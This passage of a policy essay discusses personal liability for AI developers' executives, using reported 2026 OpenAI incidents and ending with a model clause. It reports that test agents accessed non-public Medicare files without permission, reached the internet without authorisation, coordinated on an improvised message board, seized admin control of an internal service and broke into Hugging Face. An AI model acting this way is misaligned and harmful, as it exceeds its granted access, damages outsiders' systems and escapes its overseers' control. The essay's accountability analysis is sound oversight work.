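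Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the problem by punishing employees only for negligence, so that a manager who meets the required standard is not punished. They add that this works less well if courts make mistakes, because managers will then do more than the standard requires or avoid useful projects. Courts would make more mistakes about AI than about rats, since there is no agreement on how long a developer should test a model. The rule is still meant to make managers somewhat more cautious, because outsiders bear most of the harm from a dangerous release.

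Good candidates may also refuse the job. India increased the liability of independent directors in 2013, and Naaraayanan and Nielsen found that more of them then avoided company boards, especially at riskier companies that paid them little (*Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, 2021). AI companies can afford to pay their executives for the risk. The more serious difficulty is that the chief risk officer would face prosecution without the power or shares of the head of research. A law could treat the officer's written objection to a release as a strong defence, while still allowing action against the executive who overruled it.

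Critics also fear that staff will stop reporting problems. An engineer with an alarming test result might tell his manager in the corridor instead of by email, so that she can later deny knowing. But fines on companies create a similar incentive. Kraakman describes research showing that a company may monitor its staff less if its findings can be used to punish it. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms can also discourage monitoring.

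The law can reward candour instead. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposed mixed systems in which a company pays for the harm its staff cause but faces a larger penalty if it also fails to monitor or investigate them. The *Park* test similarly discourages managers from staying ignorant, because ignorance is no defence if they had the authority to find out.

A company might respond to personal liability by making a junior employee take the blame. The UK Online Safety Act does not fully prevent this, since a company can name a fairly junior compliance manager. The risk comes from letting the company choose freely whom to name. As president of the whole business, Park could not pass the blame to the manager in Baltimore. An AI law could limit the choice to people who can delay a release.

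The remaining objection is the problem of many hands. Thousands of people build a model, so nobody can prove which of them caused the harm. As with Thompson's overseers, the law can avoid this problem by punishing people for failing to do their own jobs rather than for causing the harm. The case against Park did not require proof that anyone had become ill, and the British regulator that fined Carlos Abarca of TSB did not have to show that he caused the bank's computer failure.

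Companies also find it harder to discipline employees who work in teams. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an employee who expects to escape blame within a team will take the same care only if the penalty is harsher. Naming a person in advance addresses this by making a sanction more likely. If naming the head of product raised her chance of a ban from 5% to 20%, she would wait for the tests, even though the ban would be no harsher.

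### Fines, personal sanctions or both?

People who favour holding only the company liable think it is in the best position to prevent harm. It can reorganise its testing and find out which employee was careless, and it usually has more money to compensate victims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, takes this approach. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), victims and attorneys general could both sue, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to others.

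Several proposals in Congress also concentrate on companies:

- The sponsors of a 2025 bill argue that applying product liability law to AI would make safety a priority in design, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
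- A bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down has penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.
- Another bipartisan bill would subject developers to outside audits and a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

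The daily penalties are the most interesting of these, because they grow for as long as the company refuses to comply.

The case for relying on personal sanctions is that a corporate fine often punishes the wrong people, since shareholders and junior staff may suffer while the executive who made the decision keeps her bonus. Kraakman reports this argument about securities fraud, where a company's payment to deceived investors mostly moves money from one group of innocent investors to another. Steinbuch (2007), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High-Risk Corporate Behavior*, proposed making the responsible executives bear the cost of the harm. Personal sanctions alone would not be enough for AI, because even a rich executive could not compensate the victims of an attack on a power grid, and a company that pays nothing has little reason to spend money on testing.

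Legislators may also prefer to punish companies for political reasons. In *Corporate Crime Legislation* (2004), the legal scholar Khanna asked why Congress had passed so many laws against corporate crime even though companies lobby so effectively. He suggested that these laws can satisfy public anger while sparing managers the personal liability they fear more.

Most advocates of personal sanctions for AI want them in addition to corporate liability. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues from his experience of running a food supplement company, where he says personal liability made him worry about dangers that were not on the safety checklist. He would punish leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems, but not every executive whose product fails. Tsetis has invested in Anthropic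 and xAI, so he is arguing for stricter treatment of companies he partly owns. His account is still one founder's favourable recollection of his own conduct.

Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* similarly argues for full liability for companies and possible prosecution of the people who run them. Representative Ro Khanna said in September 2026 that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things should face "either liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

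Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the harshest penalties in a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which he announced on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). According to his office's summary, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who violate the ban would face up to 20 years in prison and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A prison sentence would matter even to a founder worth billions, but juries and judges may hesitate to impose one on one of many contributors to a project.

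Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a more precise proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers computer hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage.

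Hawley's argument is mainly about companies. He said at a hearing that they might "pay a little bit more attention" to training their models if they knew they were going to be liable (quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Whether it would do so depends on who counts as a developer. If only the company counts, prosecutors would still have to show that a particular executive took part in the offence, and that executive's chance of punishment could easily be closer to 5% than 20%.

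*What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), a review of studies on deterring corporate crime, found that combinations of measures reduced offending more consistently than single ones. Polinsky and Shavell recommend combining two measures: the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless, and the state punishes individuals only if they were careless. The institute's model bill includes their rule for companies, and the Hawley-Murphy bill has a standard of care that could apply to individuals, though only for hacking.

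## What must a law specify for responsibility to be traceable after an incident?

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it can be to find out who inside an AI developer was responsible for a failure. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In July, other OpenAI agents, which the company was testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The published accounts describe the agents' actions in detail but do not identify who let the tests continue or who waited to tell Australia.

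### Who let the tests continue?

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several moments before the break-in when staff could have intervened:

1. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
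2. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity in a cyberattack evaluation. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.
3. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service as administrators. OpenAI shut that service down and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
4. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The break-in at Hugging Face followed from 11 to 13 July.

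OpenAI does not explain who the on-call staff advised, whether that person could have overruled them, or who approved the restart. The restart decision matters most, because stopping the run on 27 June would have achieved little if someone had restarted the same tests a week later.

Information also failed to reach leaders. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that it was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July. A regulator who asked only who was in charge would have found people who had not heard the warning.

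Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lets readers learn why an agent joined the attack, but not why a person allowed the tests to resume. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. However, OpenAI's own investigation process and planned repairs were outside the investigation's scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

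METR has since called for independent investigations after such incidents. The questions The Decoder reports are about the model's behaviour, the active safeguards and the training that may have caused the problem. A question about who approved the run would be easy to add.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke for the company in public and thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this" (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected that this wording played down what had happened. In his answer, Altman did not indicate who had been in charge of the tests.

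### Who decided when to tell Australia?

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. Twenty-nine days later, the team emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

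OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave much the same explanation and accepted that it would have been better to report partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation" (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

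Kwon apologised and answered questions, but his phrase "I think people" suggests he had not made the decision himself. He may also have been protecting colleagues. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A separate Senate inquiry had also asked him to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

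The Australian side is easier to trace. The documents show, for instance, that Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer of Services Australia, gave other executives "an initial heads-up" on 14 September. For OpenAI's part, the same timeline lists only a "security team". This is because a senator could request the government's emails, but nobody had an equivalent right to request OpenAI's.

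Choosing not to report can matter as much as reporting late. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew their agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said this was not a security incident. The public does not know who made that judgment.

OpenAI has since published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Employees can flag incidents, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and slightly harder ones within twelve. But Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify outsiders,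 have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have been a complex case. Kwon has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, and OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. Even so, some safety researchers doubt that a voluntary framework is enough (Fortune, 2026).

### What a regulator could have learned

If a law had already required OpenAI to assign responsibility for internal testing and incident reports, how much a regulator could have learned would have depended on which of the four kinds of duty the law imposed.

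| OpenAI must assign responsibility to | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| A level of management | Operational staff handled the alerts, under executives and a board committee | The security team handled the notice, with executives above it |
| A role | Which post could approve the restart, and whether its holder also ran the tests | Which post decided when to notify outsiders |
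| A named person | Whom to question, and whether that person knew about the June alert | Whom to ask about the 29 days, and whether anyone held the post in August |
| A person whom the state can punish | No further facts, but a stronger reason for that person to ask about warnings | No further facts, but a stronger reason to report on time |

A duty to assign responsibility to a management level would have added almost nothing to what OpenAI had already published. A duty to assign it to a specific role would have helped much more, because the regulator could have seen whether anyone had authority over the restart. If the law also requires a name, the regulator can question that person before memories fade.

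Punishment is harder to assess. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old test runs, and Kwon agreed that it might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. If the law had punished an executive for the breach itself, that executive would have had a reason not to search. A penalty for late reporting is safer, but it can also discourage searching unless the executive has a duty to search.

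Naming a responsible person would not have made that person guilty of hacking. The Australian task force is considering whether anyone committed an offence, but computer crime laws normally require a person to have intended the access, and OpenAI denies that anyone did. A separate duty to supervise the tests would avoid the need to prove that intent.

### Which decisions the duty covers

Both incidents happened during internal evaluations. If the law had required OpenAI to name only the person who approves releases, the regulator would have received the name of someone who might have had nothing to do with either incident. This is a good reason for the law to cover training, testing and internal use as well.

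The main objection is that AI developers run too many agents for executives to approve each run. According to METR, OpenAI's cyberattack experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and the review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. The law could instead put one person in charge of each testing programme and require individual approval only for certain decisions, such as switching off safeguards or resuming tests after a security breach.

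Developers could also object that the law would make testing legally risky and so encourage them to test less. This would be a serious flaw in a law that covered only tests. If the law also covers training and internal use, a developer can't escape the duty by skipping tests.

The duty to report an incident should not depend on how much harm follows. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A law limited to disasters would not have covered the breach, even though an agent that gets past one government's restrictions is a useful warning of what a more capable one might do. The drawback of a low threshold is that companies will report many trivial cases. OpenAI had already notified more than 100 organisations by October.

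### Who receives the name

The regulator needs the name. It is less clear that the public does.

Publishing the responsible person's name lets journalists question the right person and lets employees notice if that person has no real authority. It also makes it harder for a company to send whichever executive performs best at hearings. But a published name would not have helped Hugging Face much at first, because the company did not know who was behind the attack when it reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

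The strongest reason to keep the names confidential is personal safety. A gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. A chief executive of a large AI developer is already famous and can have bodyguards. A head of testing may be unknown outside the industry and live at an address that anyone can find. Criminals or foreign spies might also want to know who can switch off a developer's safeguards.

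The best compromise is to publish the job title and give the name to the regulator, as platforms already do for their compliance heads under the EU's Digital Services Act. Outsiders then have to trust the regulator to use the name. A legislature could lessen this problem by requiring the named executive to answer the regulator's questions directly, so that the company could not send a colleague who knows less.

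### Power to stop, independence and resources

A person who is responsible for a test but can't stop it would be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff only gave advice on 27 June. OpenAI now lets the staff who receive its most severe alerts end an experiment, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

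The law could let several people stop a test but require one named executive to approve restarting it. False alarms would waste expensive computing time and interrupt tests meant to make models safer, but an unnecessary pause is much easier to reverse than a break-in.

That executive should not be the only judge of her own tests. Rules such as the EU Code's keep the person who monitors risk out of research and product development, but the tests in July were safety work, so a head of safety who ran them could satisfy such a rule and still be judging her own programme. It would be better to define independence by activity and bar anyone who runs the tests in question from checking a restart. But someone outside the programme understands it less well and may simply accept what its staff say.

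The named person also needs enough resources to find problems. After the incidents, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for misbehaviour. An executive with a small staff and basic software could not have found the Medicare breach. Legislators can't sensibly set a budget, and "adequate resources" is vague, but they can require the named person to tell the board and the regulator in writing when the resources are too small. If the company refuses to provide more, it then has to explain why.

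### Changes, handovers and deputies

A list of responsible people is useful after an incident only if it shows when each person held their role. When OpenAI published its reporting framework in September, Kai Chen was the "newly appointed" head of alignment research, according to The Indian Express. A regulator who asked then who held that post would have received Chen's name, which would not show who was responsible in June. The law should therefore require companies to report changes promptly and keep earlier versions of the list.

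British banks already have to brief incoming senior managers. At an AI developer, a handover note would need to cover unresolved warnings, such as the discovery of the message board in May. If the duty covers only a handful of posts, each notice could be two lines long, which should ease the objection that small developers reorganise constantly and would spend their time filing forms.

Deputies matter because alerts can come outside office hours, when the named executive might be asleep or on a plane and unable to make a decision. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the break-in began on a Saturday. But if there are three deputies, each could later claim that another was on duty. A rota showing who was in charge at any hour solves most of this problem.

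The law should also designate a government office with somebody on duty at all hours to receive developers' reports. OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox, which shows that a developer could meet a reporting deadline without alerting anyone.

### Records of decisions

A record of the decision should state who made it, when, on what information, why, and what would make the company reconsider. If the person who allowed the July restart had written five lines covering these points, investigators could have seen which warnings he or she knew about. The record would also protect a careful manager, who could use it to show that a colleague had withheld the June warning.

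Managers can comply only on paper, by signing a standard form without reading the evidence or by writing for a future court instead of for their colleagues. Requiring a record of every test would make this worse.

Legislators can limit empty paperwork by requiring records for only a few decisions and letting the regulator compare them with the company's computer logs. If a manager wrote "no sign of unauthorised access" an hour after an alert about it, the record would be evidence against her. The regulator could also interview the people involved. Some empty forms would still go undetected, but filing a false one would be risky.

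Companies may worry that such records will help people sue them. They often have lawyers hire outside experts after a breach, partly because this can keep the experts' findings confidential. OpenAI's lawyers also hired its experts, although the company published a long report. A law could leave legal advice confidential while giving the regulator access to the decision records.

### The standard of care

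Some duties, such as reporting by a deadline, suit a fixed rule. A regulator could check without expert witnesses whether OpenAI told Australia within three days, because it would only need the dates. A fixed deadline can produce hasty and mistaken reports, since a weakness can take time to confirm. Services Australia needed until 15 September to confirm this one. But an early report can be labelled provisional, and it could have let the agency start checking a month sooner.

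The restart on 7 July needs a more flexible standard, because reasonable experts could disagree about whether to wait. In the manager's favour, OpenAI had repaired the known weakness, and the agents later escaped through a different one that nobody knew about. But agents had taken control of an internal service only days before the restart, and staff had not yet worked out what all the messages between them meant.

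Strict liability would avoid that argument, but it would punish a manager who had done everything well. Requiring proof of recklessness would be too lenient, because a manager who never heard about the June alert would almost always escape liability. The better test is whether the manager took reasonable steps given what she knew and should have found out. This test still leaves much to a court's judgment, so the regulator would need to publish guidance with examples.

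### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration, not an existing or proposed law. A real law would also need definitions, penalties and a right of appeal.

> (1) A provider that trains, tests, uses internally or releases a model with systemic risk must put one executive in charge of each of these activities and one in charge of reporting incidents. (2) The executive in charge of an activity must have the power to stop it at once, and the staff, information and computing power to judge its risks. After a serious warning, the activity may resume only if that executive and another who does not run it both agree. (3) The provider must give the regulator the names of these executives and their deputies, and tell it of any change within two working days. The regulator must keep the names confidential unless it publishes a finding against the person. (4) Anyone who decides to continue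 or resume an activity after a serious warning must record the reasons within 24 hours. A departing executive must give these records to the successor. (5) The executive in charge of reporting must search for incidents and notify the regulator and those affected within 72 hours after the provider has reason to suspect one, even if the facts are incomplete. (6) Each executive must take the steps that a competent person in the post would take, given what he or she knew or should have found out.

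The wording works as follows:

- "Trains, tests, uses internally or releases" covers both 2026 incidents. A company could still argue about where one activity ends and another begins, so it should write down the boundaries.
- "One executive" prevents a committee from sharing the job until nobody has it. The same person may hold several posts, which keeps the clause workable for a small developer.
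- "The power to stop it at once" means that the executive does not first have to persuade the head of research. The clause does not prevent the company from giving junior staff the same power.
- "A serious warning" would need a definition, such as evidence that a model has bypassed a restriction or entered a system without permission. On that definition, the alert of 27 June would very probably count.
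- "Another who does not run it" would have put a second person in the decision of 7 July. The two could still agree too easily, but the regulator would know whom to ask.
- "Their deputies" covers nights and weekends. The regulator's guidance could require a rota.
- "Unless it publishes a finding" protects people who have done nothing wrong, at the price of some public scrutiny.
- "Continue or resume" requires no paperwork from someone who stops a test, so the easier choice is also the more cautious one.
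- "Within 24 hours" makes it harder to invent reasons after the damage is known.
- "Must search for incidents" removes the advantage of not looking.
- "Within 72 hours" is the period in which EU companies must normally report a breach of personal data to the authorities. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August, so it would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest.
- "Knew or should have found out" covers an executive whom nobody told about the June alert. She would have to show that she had a sensible system for hearing about such alerts, but she would not be liable merely because the agents found a weakness that no competent person would have expected.
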